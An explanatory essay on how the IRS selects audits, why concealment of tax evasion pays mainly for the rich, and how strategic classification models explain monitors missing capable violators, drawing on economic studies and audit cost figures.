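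Much of the spike came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the earnings of low-paid workers and can exceed the tax they owe. When Black and colleagues excluded claimants with little or no self-employment income, the spike almost disappeared.

The IRS does most of these audits by mail. It sends a letter asking for proof, for example that a child lived with the claimant, and may hold back the refund until the matter is settled. If the claimant doesn't reply, the IRS treats the silence as an admission and disallows the credit. An earlier study that Black and colleagues cite found that up to 75% of EITC audits by mail ended in a finding of non-compliance because the claimant did not reply, the letter could not be delivered or the reply was inadequate.

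Some of those people had surely claimed the credit wrongly, but others may have moved or failed to understand the letter. The IRS may therefore be recording honest people as violators, which is the reverse of an examination failure. The audit also looks more productive when people don't reply, because the examiner spends almost no time on the case and the IRS keeps the money.

Black and colleagues estimated the cost of an audit by multiplying the examiner's hours by the examiner's pay, then averaging over returns of similar type and income. Audits in the top tenth cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. Black and colleagues then replaced the fixed number of audits with a fixed budget of $125 million a year, their estimate of what the IRS had been spending on examiners' time.

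To raise the most money from a fixed sum, an agency should rank returns by

predicted revenue / cost of the audit

and work down the list until the money runs out. A return that would yield $1,000 for $25 of an examiner's time scores 40, and comes ahead of one that would yield $20,000 for $1,000 of time, which scores 20.

This ranking selected lower earners almost exclusively, whichever model supplied the predictions. That included the regression, whose predictions had led to more audits of high earners when every audit counted equally. In the simulation, with the regression's predictions, $125 million of examiners' time brought in $21.1 billion under this ranking, compared with $2.2 billion when the IRS ranked audits by predicted amount and ignored cost.

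### The opposite result from in-person audits

Other economists found that audits of the rich bring in the most revenue per dollar spent. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) covers about 710,000 in-person audits of returns for the same years, 2010 to 2014. Each dollar spent on auditing someone in the bottom half brought in $0.96, compared with $4.25 for the top 1% and $6.29 for the top 0.1%. Audits of the top 0.1% cost more, about $15,200 each against $5,200 in the bottom half, but they brought in about $95,500 against $5,000.

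The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measure different audits. Boning and colleagues excluded mail audits from their comparison by income. Their $0.96 is the return from having an examiner spend around 28 hours on a low earner's affairs. It doesn't measure the return from mail audits, which take an hour or two and are how the IRS audits most low earners. Black and colleagues used the average cost of the audits the IRS did at each income level, so their figures for the poor mostly reflect the low cost of mail audits.

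Boning and colleagues also count costs differently. Examiners' pay for the hours they spend on cases is only about a fifth of what an in-person audit costs. The rest goes to training, managers, benefits, buildings, computers and central administration. Boning and colleagues had internal IRS accounts of these other costs, which earlier researchers had not used. They report average costs for mail audits separately, so the two kinds of audit can be compared under both methods of accounting.

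| Average per audit | By mail | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner's hours | 1.4 | 28.7 |
| Examiner's pay for those hours | $31 | $1,097 |
| Full cost | $564 | $6,418 |
| Revenue | $1,204 | $13,930 |
| Revenue per dollar of examiner's pay | $39 | $13 |
| Revenue per dollar of full cost | $2.13 | $2.17 |

Mail audits return three times as much per dollar as in-person audits if we count only examiners' pay, as Black and colleagues did. If we count all costs, the two kinds return about the same on average, and in-person audits of the top 1% return roughly twice as much per dollar as the average mail audit. An agency that ranked audits by return on full cost would therefore have good reason to start with the rich.

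Even counting only examiners' pay, the simulation's figures are too high to take literally. Revenue of $21.1 billion at a cost of $125 million is $169 per dollar, over four times what mail audits actually brought in. Better selection may account for part of that difference. But Black and colleagues took their revenue figures from random audits of whole returns and their costs from ordinary operational audits, many of them letters about a single credit. In the simulation, a cheap letter therefore finds everything a full audit would, but a real letter asking where a child lives would not uncover the plumber's cash jobs.

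The full-cost comparison also has a weakness, because it spreads buildings and central administration over all audits, though one more audit may not need more of either. Boning and colleagues estimate that 27% of the cost of an in-person audit is fixed, which would raise the return on additional audits to $1.31 for the bottom half and $5.82 for the top 1%. They give no such estimate for mail audits. If most of the $564 pays for systems that the IRS must run anyway, another letter might cost little more than the examiner's $31, and additional letters would again look very attractive.

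### Did the IRS rank by return?

Black and colleagues suggest that pressure to raise net revenue on a shrinking budget may help explain why the IRS audited so many low earners. Boning and colleagues could check part of this explanation because the share of returns that the IRS audited in person fell from 0.21% to 0.11% between tax years 2010 and 2014. If managers had cut the least profitable audits first, the average yield of the remaining ones would have risen. It barely changed, from $11.0 to $11.2 per dollar of examiners' pay, and the cuts fell on all income groups, somewhat more heavily at the top. IRS officials told the economists that the agency tries to maintain compliance among all kinds of taxpayers as well as raise revenue.

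So the IRS was probably not ranking in-person audits by financial return. The low cost of letters may have had more influence on the balance between letters and visits. Black and colleagues report that from 2010 to 2019 the number of examiners who work by mail fell by 15%, while the number who do in-person audits fell by 25% to 40%. An agency that loses the people who can audit the rich can end up sending more letters to the poor even without a biased model.

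### Costs that arrive later

An audit also raises what people pay in later years. Boning and colleagues compared randomly audited taxpayers with similar people whom the IRS had not selected. The audited group paid about $300 a year more, and the difference lasted through all 14 years of data. These extra payments were worth about 3.2 times what the audit itself brought in.

Including the effects of audits on later payments raises the return on additional in-person audits to about $5 per dollar spent in the bottom half of the income distribution and more than $12 above the 90th percentile. The published version, by Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), reports the same figures. The evidence for the top 1% alone is too noisy to show whether audits raise or lower their later payments, so the $12 figure best describes people between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

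These estimates come from audits in which an examiner looks at the whole return, and they may not apply to audits by mail. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that face-to-face audits generally increase later compliance strongly, whereas mail audits sometimes reduce it. A mail audit may therefore cost the IRS little in the year it is sent but reduce revenue in later years.

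Audits also impose costs on taxpayers, which Black and colleagues could not measure. Boning and colleagues used an IRS survey to value the time and money people spend on an audit. They estimate that in-person audits cost taxpayers in the bottom half $1.40 for each dollar of net revenue, including the tax they end up paying, against $1.13 for those in the 90th to 99th percentiles. The survey is unlikely to capture everything that matters to a low-paid family waiting for a refund, so the true gap may well be wider.

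### Race and the no-change rate

The choice of target can also produce disparities between groups that the agency does not identify in its data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not collect data on race, so they inferred it statistically from names and places of residence. Most of the disparity arose among EITC claimants.

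The researchers simulated different ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit. When they selected the returns with the most under-reported tax, Black taxpayers did not face higher audit rates. Their rates tended to rise when the researchers minimised the no-change rate, or looked for wrongly paid credits instead of all under-reported tax. Limiting the share of complicated returns, which take longer to audit, had a similar effect.

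This supports the earlier result on income, although the two studies share three authors and both depend on the IRS's random audits. In both studies, a preference for cases that examiners can settle easily moved audits towards people with less money or simpler returns. An official could defend each of these choices as a way to avoid bothering honest taxpayers or wasting staff time, without intending the disparity.

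### The IRS in 2026

In *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (September 2026), Hood reports that audits still focus overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, and that middle-income earners are the least likely to be audited. The "richest" are probably a narrow group. Black and colleagues report that the audit rate for people with incomes between $1 million and $5 million fell from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016, and it fell further to 0.9% for tax year 2021.

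The agency now has far fewer people to do audits. *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Internal Revenue Service* (Hill, 2025) reports that its total workforce fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025. The staff who conduct audits and collect unpaid tax numbered 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024, 19,612 a year later, and 17,517 in January 2026, according to an inspector general's report summarised in Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. Taxgirl reports that officials in the division for small businesses and the self-employed told the inspector general they had stopped opening new examinations from March 2025 until the end of that fiscal year because they did not know what resources they would have.

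Revenue from examinations fell by 35% in fiscal 2025, a drop of $3.5 billion according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Revenue from collecting unpaid tax rose by 17% between fiscal 2023 and 2025, largely because the IRS resumed automated notices that it had paused during the pandemic. When staff leave, the IRS can keep sending automated notices but cannot continue auditing a partnership.

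Officials hope software will make up for some of the losses. They told the New York Times that AI and other tools could help the IRS choose audit targets more effectively and investigate with fewer staff, according to a September 2026 article in The Accountant. The Accountant also reported that the government has not released comprehensive plans. Who would face those audits depends heavily on whether the software ranks returns by the chance of an error, the size of the error, or its size per dollar spent on the audit. The IRS used AI models to find large errors in at least one project, when it selected part of its 2021 research sample.

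## Why concealment pays for some violators and not others

Offshore accounts and layered partnerships hide income from examiners, but few people below the very top of the income distribution use them. A likely reason is that hiding money well costs about the same whatever the amount. A shell company and a lawyer's opinion letter may be cheap for someone hiding a million dollars, but they would cost a plumber more than the tax on her cash jobs.

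### Evasion as a gamble

The standard economic model of tax evasion comes from Allingham and Sandmo's *Income tax evasion* (1972). In it, a taxpayer chooses how much income to leave off her return. She keeps the tax on the hidden income if the tax agency doesn't notice, and pays that tax plus a penalty if it does.

Let *y* be her income, *τ* the tax rate, *g* the share of income she hides, *p* the chance that the agency catches her, and *θ* the penalty as a fraction of the evaded tax. Compared with reporting honestly, she gains *τgy* if she gets away with it and loses *θτgy* if she doesn't. On average she gains

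*τgy* × [1 − *p*(1 + *θ*)]

With a 10% chance of detection and a 75% penalty, a taxpayer gains an average of 82.5 cents for each dollar of tax she evades. Economists who used this model generally assumed that an audit uncovers all evasion. This assumption sets *r* to 1 in the formula *p* = *s* × *r*, so a taxpayer can escape detection only by not being selected for an audit.

### Paying for a lower chance of detection

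Guyton and colleagues drop this assumption in an appendix. Their taxpayer can pay a fixed cost *κ* to lower her chance of detection from *p*₀ to *p*₁. The payment could buy an offshore account, a chain of partnerships, or a legal opinion supporting a doubtful deduction. With a legal opinion, the agency may lose in court even if the examiner sees everything.

Consider a risk-neutral taxpayer, who cares only about the average outcome, and suppose she hides the same share of her income either way. Her expected gain is *τgy* × [1 − *p*₀(1 + *θ*)] if she evades openly, and *τgy* × [1 − *p*₁(1 + *θ*)] − *κ* if she pays for concealment. The second is larger when

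*τ* × *g* × *y* × (1 + *θ*) × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) > *κ*

The left side is the bill she would face if caught, multiplied by the fall in her chance of having to pay it.

Suppose a taxpayer hides 10% of her income, the tax rate is 30%, and the penalty is 75% of the unpaid tax. Concealment costs $20,000 a year and lowers the chance of detection from 0.10 to 0.01. It therefore reduces her expected bill by 0.30 × 0.10 × 1.75 × 0.09 = $0.004725 per dollar of income, so it pays at incomes above $20,000 / 0.004725, or about $4.2 million. Someone who earns $100,000 would spend $20,000 to reduce her expected bill by about $470.

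The income at which concealment becomes worth buying depends heavily on the audit rate and how long the structure lasts. At the 0.9% audit rate for incomes of $1 million to $5 million, even perfect concealment would be worth $20,000 a year only to someone with an income above $42 million. But if a single $20,000 payment buys a structure that lasts ten years, the threshold falls back to about $4.2 million. Concealment is also worth more to people who use it to hide a larger share of their income.

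### More audits, more concealment

If the chance of detecting open evasion rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and the chance of detecting concealed evasion stays the same, the threshold above which concealment pays falls from $4.2 million to about $1.3 million. Guyton and colleagues prove more generally that adding audits that cannot detect concealed evasion never reduces the use of concealment and usually increases it.

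Extra audits would probably catch a few more concealed cases too, but this would make little difference if examiners recognise them as rarely as before.

| | Chance of detecting open evasion | Chance of detecting concealed evasion | Concealment pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.01 | $4.2 million |
| More audits, all blind to concealment | 0.30 | 0.01 | $1.3 million |
| Three times as many of the same audits | 0.30 | 0.03 | $1.4 million |
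| Same number of audits, better at seeing through concealment | 0.10 | 0.05 | $7.6 million |

The effect stops once open evasion no longer pays, which with a 75% penalty happens when the chance of detection reaches 1/1.75, or about 57%. From then on, people choose between concealment and honesty, and the threshold stays at about $680,000. Better audits have the opposite effect from more audits, although Guyton and colleagues warn that better ones could make even more elaborate concealment worth buying.

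People who feel safer hide more, so concealment can make random audits show the reverse of the true pattern. Suppose ordinary earners hide 10% of their income and examiners find 80% of what they hide, while the rich hide 15% and examiners find 10% of it. The audits will show under-reporting of 8% among ordinary earners and 1.5% among the rich.

### What risk aversion changes

Most people dislike risk and will pay more than the expected saving to avoid a large bill. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion, which is how strongly someone dislikes gambling a given percentage of their wealth. At a fairly ordinary value of 3, the threshold falls from $4.2 million to about $3.8 million if nothing else in the example changes.

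Risk aversion matters more for how much the rich want to hide. If relative risk aversion is the same at every income, people hide a constant share of their income, so the amount they hide grows with income while the cost of concealment stays the same. If relative risk aversion declines with income, the share they hide also grows. Guyton and colleagues prove that in both cases there is an income above which every taxpayer who wants to evade will pay for concealment.

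The proof does not cover people who are equally averse to losing a given sum at any income. A billionaire like this would hide no more money than a shopkeeper and might never recover the fixed cost of concealment. Guyton and colleagues think this is unrealistic because concealment is widespread among people with the highest incomes.

A more serious problem is that the underlying model, which treats evasion as a gamble, predicts far too much of it. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2007) calculate in *Why do people pay taxes* that evasion has an expected return of 91% to 98.5% at observed audit and penalty rates. The model therefore implies that everyone should hide some income, but only about 30% of taxpayers do. At the odds in the example, a taxpayer would need a relative risk aversion of about 33 to choose to hide only 10% of her income.

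Some people never evade taxes partly because employers and banks report most people's income to the IRS, which limits what they can hide. Some may also be honest. Sandmo's later review, *An Evasive Topic*, revisits why some people never evade and considers other assumptions about taxpayers' preferences. The model is therefore more useful for predicting how a determined evader will act than who will become one.

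### Advisers and their clients

Few taxpayers design their own shelters. Suppose an adviser spends $1 million to develop a scheme and $10,000 to set it up for each client, and charges only enough to cover these costs. A single client would pay $1,010,000 and would need an income of about $214 million to justify it. With 100 clients, each pays $20,000, as in the example. With 1,000, each pays $11,000, and the income needed drops to $2.3 million.

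The accounting firm KPMG sold four tax shelters to more than 350 people between 1997 and 2001 and earned over $124 million from them, or roughly $350,000 a client. These figures come from *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), a report by staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, as summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Urges Crackdown on Tax Shelter Abuse*. One of the shelters, BLIPS, produced paper losses to offset clients' income and cut the federal taxes of 169 clients by $1.4 billion, about $8.3 million each. CBS News reported that its buyers typically had $20 million or more in capital gains or ordinary income. The IRS later judged three of the four shelters potentially abusive or illegal.

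Many more people could in principle afford concealment if they shared the cost, but sellers have a reason to keep their client lists short. Alstadsaeter and colleagues say that the offshore industry usually serves only people with more than $20 million, or sometimes $50 million, to invest, because each additional client increases the risk that the authorities will catch the bank or law firm. They argue that this limited supply explains why evasion rises steeply with wealth.

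The fixed-cost model and the supply model both predict concealment among the richest taxpayers, so finding it there doesn't show which model is right. But the models imply different remedies. If sellers turn away moderately rich customers who are willing to pay, penalizing sellers may achieve more than auditing more taxpayers.

### A test at Philippine customs

In *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, Yang (2008) tested the fixed-cost argument on importers. The Philippine government required private inspectors to check goods from nine countries before shipping, but exempted shipments worth less than $5,000. Smugglers split their cargoes into small batches or understated their value to qualify for the exemption. In 1990 the government cut the limit to $2,500 and then to $500. Imports from all other countries needed no inspection, so Yang could use them for comparison.

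The share of imports from the nine countries arriving in shipments valued between $500 and $5,000 fell from 5.1% to 3.7%. Over the same period, the share going to export processing zones rose from 4.9% to 9.1%, while the share for other countries rose only from 5.2% to 5.7%. These zones let licensed manufacturers import materials free of duty and inspection. An importer had to set up a business in a zone or find a willing partner there, but could then bring in each shipment cheaply.

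Importers moved more of their trade to the zones when tariffs were higher and volumes larger, as expected if switching has a fixed cost. The link with tariffs also suggests that they were avoiding duty and not just inspection delays. Yang could not rule out that the reform left total duty avoidance unchanged. However, some firms may have moved to the zones and used the exemption legally, and customs data cannot show smuggling that bypassed customs.

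### Costlier cases under a fixed budget

Concealment can also lead to more audits of people who don't use it. Guyton and colleagues model an agency that divides a fixed budget between high earners and low earners. To raise the most revenue, it should spend until the last dollar brings in the same amount from each group:

*R*′ₕ / *c*ₕ = *R*′ₗ / *c*ₗ

Here *R*′ is the revenue from one more audit in a group and *c* is the cost of that audit. If concealment raises *c*ₕ, the cost of auditing a high earner, the agency will audit fewer high earners. Whether it audits more low earners depends on how quickly *R*′ for high earners falls as the agency audits more of them.

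Suppose the agency has $20 million and spends half on 1,000 audits of high earners at $10,000 each, and half on 10,000 audits of low earners at $1,000 each. Concealment then doubles the cost of a high-income audit. If doubling the number of audits in a group lowers the revenue from the next audit by about 30%, the agency's best response is to cut high-income audits to 333 and raise low-income audits to 13,333. If the drop is 75% instead, the first few hundred high-income audits bring in too much revenue to give up, so the agency keeps 586 and cuts low-income audits to about 8,300 to pay for them.

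In general, low-income audits increase when −*N*ₕ*R*″ₕ / *R*′ₕ is below 1, where *N*ₕ is the number of high-income audits and *R*″ₕ measures how fast their yield declines. This increase depends on the budget being fixed. An agency that could keep adding audits until an extra one just covered its cost would cut high-income audits and leave the number of low-income audits unchanged.

Guyton and colleagues do not estimate which case applies to the IRS. They cite a study of operational audits in which audits of complex partnerships returned $20 for each dollar spent and audits of simple ones returned $10, so a harder audit can still return more per dollar.

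### When skill replaces money

Some concealment costs almost nothing. Guyton and colleagues point out that self-employed people at all income levels use cash to hide transactions, possibly even from auditors. Other evaders may know enough to do themselves what a rich person pays an adviser to do. If one of them can get the same protection for $500 worth of effort, the threshold in the example falls from $4.2 million to about $106,000.

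Whether concealment pays still depends on the amount at stake relative to the person's own cost of hiding it, but income no longer predicts who will find it worthwhile. Kim and Tajima (2022), in *Smuggling and Border Enforcement*, describe border controls as sorting smugglers by skill, since the most skilled can find other ways across. A monitor that relied on wealth to identify its blind spots would miss skilled violators like these.

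### Concealment that leaves a trail

The structure used to conceal a violation may itself attract audits. Suppose the agency audits 12.5% of open evaders and recognises 80% of the violations it examines, so an open evader's chance of detection is 0.10. It audits concealers at the same rate but recognises only 8% of their violations, so their chance is 0.01. If the agency learns to spot the structure from the outside and audits everyone who uses it, a concealer's chance of detection rises to 0.08 and the threshold rises to about $19 million. If examiners also learn to recognise more than 10% of these violations, concealment becomes riskier than open evasion at any income.

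Using an adviser also creates evidence, because an adviser's client list can expose every customer at once. Alstadsaeter and colleagues could study Scandinavian evaders only because such lists leaked, and Guyton and colleagues credit whistleblowers with helping the United States start to find offshore wealth.

Harsher penalties for concealment would do little without better detection. Suppose a risk-neutral tax evader faces a 10% chance of the ordinary penalty, but can reduce the chance of being caught to 1% by concealing the evasion at no cost. The evader would still choose concealment unless the penalty for it exceeded 16.5 times the evaded tax.

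Evaders can also respond to a crackdown by moving their assets somewhere safer. According to Alstadsæter and colleagues, earlier campaigns against offshore evasion mostly pushed assets into safer havens. But in *Tax evasion and tax avoidance*, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues found that wealthy Norwegians who disclosed hidden assets under government pressure paid 30% more tax afterward and did not turn to legal avoidance instead. This is good evidence that some evaders stop when concealment becomes riskier. However, the study followed people who came forward, so it would not include those who found a safer haven.

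## How a classifier errs when its subjects differ in ability to adapt

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects can spend effort or money to change their observed features in response to the rule, as when people adjust their returns, applications or shipments to suit a monitor. Its founding result is that a designer who knows how much they must spend can correct for these changes when setting the rule. But the correction relies on everyone having to spend the same amount. When some subjects can adapt more easily than others, a single rule makes errors that even perfect training data would not remove, and the violators who benefit are the ones who adapt most easily.

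### Correcting for a cost that everyone shares

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but parents who found out could buy books that nobody would read. The paper models this as a game in which the designer publishes a rule and each subject then decides whether to change their features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). A subject makes the change only if the better outcome is worth more than the cost. The designer wants the rule to classify each subject correctly according to their original features.

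Suppose a monitor scores every subject between 0 and 1 for how compliant they look, and the violators are those whose original score is below 0.5. Everyone will put in up to 1 unit of effort to avoid an examination, and raising a score by *d* takes 4*d* units, so nobody will raise their score by more than 0.25. With the cut-off at 0.5, violators with original scores of 0.25 or more can reach it and avoid examination. If the designer moves the cut-off to 0.75, every compliant subject can still reach it, but no violator can.

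Hardt and colleagues prove that a similar correction works for many features at once if costs are separable. In the simplest case, each state has a price and moving to a higher-priced state costs the difference, so a family with 50 books pays for 50 more to appear to own 100. The designer can then rank subjects by the price of their state alone and use labelled examples to find a cut-off whose error is as close as the designer likes to the lowest possible. For general cost functions, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist.

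Later work has extended both the positive and the negative results. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves that, for linear scores, the designer does best to raise the cut-off by the most that a subject can profitably add to its score. But *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a very simple class of rules that becomes impossible to learn from examples once subjects respond, even when all subjects face the same costs.

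### Two groups with unequal costs

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) drops the assumption that everyone faces the same cost of raising their score. Its main example is university admission, where some applicants can afford coaching that raises their test scores without making them better students. Group A can raise its scores more cheaply than group B. The designer knows both groups' costs and who is qualified, but has to publish one rule for everybody.

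For a monitor, "pass" means "not examined", and group A is the more capable group. An unqualified applicant who is admitted corresponds to a violator the monitor does not flag, and a qualified applicant who is rejected corresponds to an innocent person it flags.

Let *τ* be the true cut-off and *c*ₐ(*x*) the cost for group A of reaching score *x* from zero. The rule that sorts group A perfectly sets the bar at the highest score that someone starting at *τ* can afford:

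*σ*ₐ = *c*ₐ⁻¹(*c*ₐ(*τ*) + 1)

The formula for group B is the same, but with B's costs. Suppose raising a score by *x* costs 2*x* for the capable group and 4*x* for the other, and the true cut-off is 0.5 for both. Capable subjects can raise their scores by 0.5, so the ideal cut-off for them is 1.0. The others can raise theirs by only 0.25, so their ideal cut-off is 0.75.

A designer would never choose a cut-off below 0.75, because raising it to 0.75 stops more violators without flagging anyone innocent. No one can reach a cut-off above 1.0. Hu and colleagues call the cut-offs in between undominated, because none is better than another for every designer.

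At a cut-off of 0.9, capable subjects pass if their original score was 0.4 or higher, so the monitor misses capable violators who started between 0.4 and 0.5. Less capable subjects pass only if they started at 0.65 or higher, so the monitor flags innocent ones who started between 0.5 and 0.65. The table's counts assume 1,000 subjects in each group, with original scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

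| Cut-off | Capable violators who pass | Less capable innocents flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 250 (scores 0.25 to 0.5) | 0 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 100 (scores 0.4 to 0.5) | 150 (scores 0.5 to 0.65) | 250 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 250 (scores 0.5 to 0.75) | 250 |

Hu and colleagues prove that whenever one group can adapt with less effort, no undominated rule flags an innocent member of that group or passes a violator from the other. The same holds for rules with several features if effort increases linearly with the change in each feature. In the example, every undominated rule except those at the two ends of the range both passes violators from the capable group and flags innocent members of the other.

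The total number of errors stays the same in the example because each further improvement in score takes the same effort, the groups are equal in size and the scores are evenly spread. If each improvement takes more effort than the last, the designer makes the fewest errors at the strict end, where all the errors are false alarms. If each takes less effort than the last, the designer makes the fewest errors at the lenient end, where all the errors are missed violators.

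A designer who aims for overall accuracy will tend to accept misses among capable subjects when they are few. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 subjects are capable. With a cut-off of 0.75, the monitor misses 25 violators and flags nobody innocent, so it classifies 97.5% of subjects correctly. But those 25 are half of all the capable violators. A cut-off of 1.0 would avoid these misses but flag 225 innocent people, so the designer would choose it only if one missed violator were worse than nine false alarms.

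A designer who could set a separate cut-off for each group would make no errors. Universities usually can't do this, because the law often protects those groups. A tax agency can treat high incomes separately, and the IRS does, but this helps only to the extent that income predicts capability.

Hu and colleagues show that lowering costs for the less capable group can backfire. In one of their examples, only the designer gains from a subsidy. The designer pays about 44% of group B's costs and then raises the cut-off from 0.398 to 0.546, because the two groups are now easier to sort together. Some qualified members of group B, all of whom had passed before, now fail. Members of both groups who still pass have to spend more to do so, even after the subsidy.

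### When the monitor can examine only a few

Hu and colleagues put no limit on the number of subjects a rule can reject, but a monitor can flag only as many cases as its examiners can handle. Suppose the examiners can handle 50 of the 2,000 subjects in the table. The monitor then has to lower its cut-off to 0.3. Every capable subject can reach that score, including those who started at zero. The only subjects who can't are the 50 in the other group who started below 0.05.

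All 50 examinations therefore fall on less capable violators. If examiners recognise the violations in front of them, the no-change rate is zero and the monitor looks perfect, even though 950 violators have escaped, including all 500 capable ones. The monitor would flag no capable subjects until the cut-off rose above 0.5, and by then it would be examining one subject in eight. By comparison, the IRS examined well under 1% of individual returns in the years that Black and colleagues studied.

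The result is more extreme than anything in the tax data, where the richest taxpayers have the highest audit rates. A taxpayer cannot easily disguise every mark of wealth, and the IRS runs separate programmes for high incomes. But the result in the example occurs even when labels are unbiased and examiners make no mistakes. If examiners also fail to recognise most concealed violations, even more go undetected.

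### What stricter rules cost honest subjects

A stricter cut-off also imposes costs on innocent people who pass. In the example, an honest person who starts at 0.6 has to spend money to reach 0.75, perhaps on an accountant who makes an unusual but truthful return look ordinary. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost of passing for deserving subjects. The average includes those who would decide that passing isn't worth it.

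Applied to the example, with 1 as the value of avoiding an examination, the burden on honest subjects is as follows.

| Cut-off | Capable group | Less capable group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Milli and colleagues prove that any rule more accurate than the naive one, which ignores adaptation, also imposes a heavier burden. If one group's costs of adapting are a fixed multiple of the other's, raising the cut-off never narrows the gap between their burdens. They recommend that institutions consider cut-offs between the naive and the most accurate, accepting some gaming in return for a lighter burden.

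Milli and colleagues illustrate the gap with 301,536 credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so they would have to raise their scores by more to meet a higher cut-off. The data don't show how much effort or money it takes to raise a score, so the researchers had to assume an amount per point. The case study therefore demonstrates unequal starting positions better than unequal ability to adapt.

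Hu and colleagues study who fails a classifier's rule, and Milli and colleagues study the burden of passing it. Both results mean that tightening a monitor's rule to catch capable violators shifts the burden onto honest people who are less able to adapt.

Some of that spending may be useful. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models subjects who can either fake improvement or actually improve, as a student can either cheat or study. If improving takes more effort than faking but raises scores further, a stricter cut-off can lead more people to improve. If a taxpayer responds to a monitor by keeping better records and declaring all her income, the tax agency would hardly consider her effort wasted.

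### Audits as a price on faking

In none of these models can the designer verify a subject's features. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the designer also check what subjects claim. For each feature that subjects can fake, the designer chooses a probability of detection, *p*, and a penalty. If *Δ* is the difference to the subject between being accepted and being caught, faking costs

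cost of the fake + *p* × *Δ*

The audit therefore works like a tax on each fakeable feature. The running example is a lender who scores applicants on income, a credential and stated assets. Applicants can raise their income or lie about it. They can earn the credential but not forge it, and they can inflate their stated assets but cannot honestly raise them. One applicant is a point short of acceptance. Acceptance is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so *Δ* is 2.

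| Way to gain the missing point | Cost without audits | Cost with 5% detection | Cost with 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise real income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Overstate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Overstate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant overstates her assets when the chance of detection is 5%, but earns the credential when it is 40%. The applicant and the scoring rule are the same in both cases, so whether people game a feature depends partly on how often the lender checks it.

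An applicant saves 0.4 by faking the asset credential instead of earning it, and 0.3 by faking the income credential. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call this saving the rent, *D*, and prove that an audit stops the faking of a feature when *p* × *Δ* is at least *D*. In the example, the lender must detect faked assets with 20% probability and faked income with 15% probability. It must audit both, because an applicant who faces checks only on assets will lie about income. Subjects who know more ways to fake are therefore harder to deter. When subjects differ in which features they can fake and the lender has a fixed number of inspections, choosing the best set of features to audit is NP-hard.

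Deterring everyone is seldom worth the cost. Suppose the lender audits all claims at the same rate *p*, and applicants differ in *Δ*, the amount they lose if caught. The audit deters only those whose *Δ* is at least *D*/*p*. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, unless deterring everyone is cheap enough, the best uniform audit rate deters only the applicants with the most to lose and allows some gaming by the others.

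For example, suppose 1,000 would-be fakers each have a rent of 0.4, and their losses are spread evenly from 1 to 5. Deterring one faker is worth 1 to the lender, and each percentage point of detection costs 25. At 20% detection, the lender deters 750 people at a cost of 500, for a net gain of 250. At 40%, it deters all 1,000 at a cost of 1,000, for no net gain. The best rate for the lender is 20%, so the 250 people who still fake at that rate are not a sign that the audits have failed.

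More audits can also do harm, because some will wrongly accuse honest people. Once the detection rate is high enough to deter the gamers, raising it further only adds false accusations. Agents respond to the product of the detection rate and the penalty, so a lender who doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer harsher penalties and fewer checks than a planner who counts that harm.

### If capability also lowers the chance of detection

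Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that everyone who fakes a given feature in a given way is equally likely to be detected. They do not prove what happens when capable subjects are less likely to be detected, so any claim about that case is an inference from their model.

With *p* split as before into the chance of selection, *s*, and the chance of recognition, *r*, the audit deters a subject when

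*s* × *r* × *Δ* ≥ *D*

In the asset claims example, the rent is 0.4 and *Δ* is 2. If checks expose 80% of simple fakes, the lender can deter simple fakers by checking 25% of claims. If checks expose only 10% of concealed fakes, *s*, the share of claims checked, would have to be 2, so even checking every claim would not deter the concealers. Raising the rate from 25% to 100% would catch a few more concealers, but it would deter no one else and would subject honest applicants to four times as many checks.

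When everyone faces the same chance of detection, the fakers who remain after the designer has chosen the best audit rate are those with the least to lose. When the chances differ, the designer has to rank subjects by *r* × *Δ*, their loss multiplied by the chance that a check exposes them. Capable fakers can then stay undeterred even if they have a lot to lose.

Capability protects violators less when they have more to lose than others if caught, or when concealment costs money. A capable person may, for example, risk a professional licence. In the lender example, a concealer's loss would have to be eight times a simple faker's for the same audit rate to deter both. Paying for concealment, as the taxpayer does with the fixed price of a shell company, reduces the rent. If concealment costs an extra 0.2, the concealer's rent falls to 0.2, and the lender can only just deter her by checking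 every claim.

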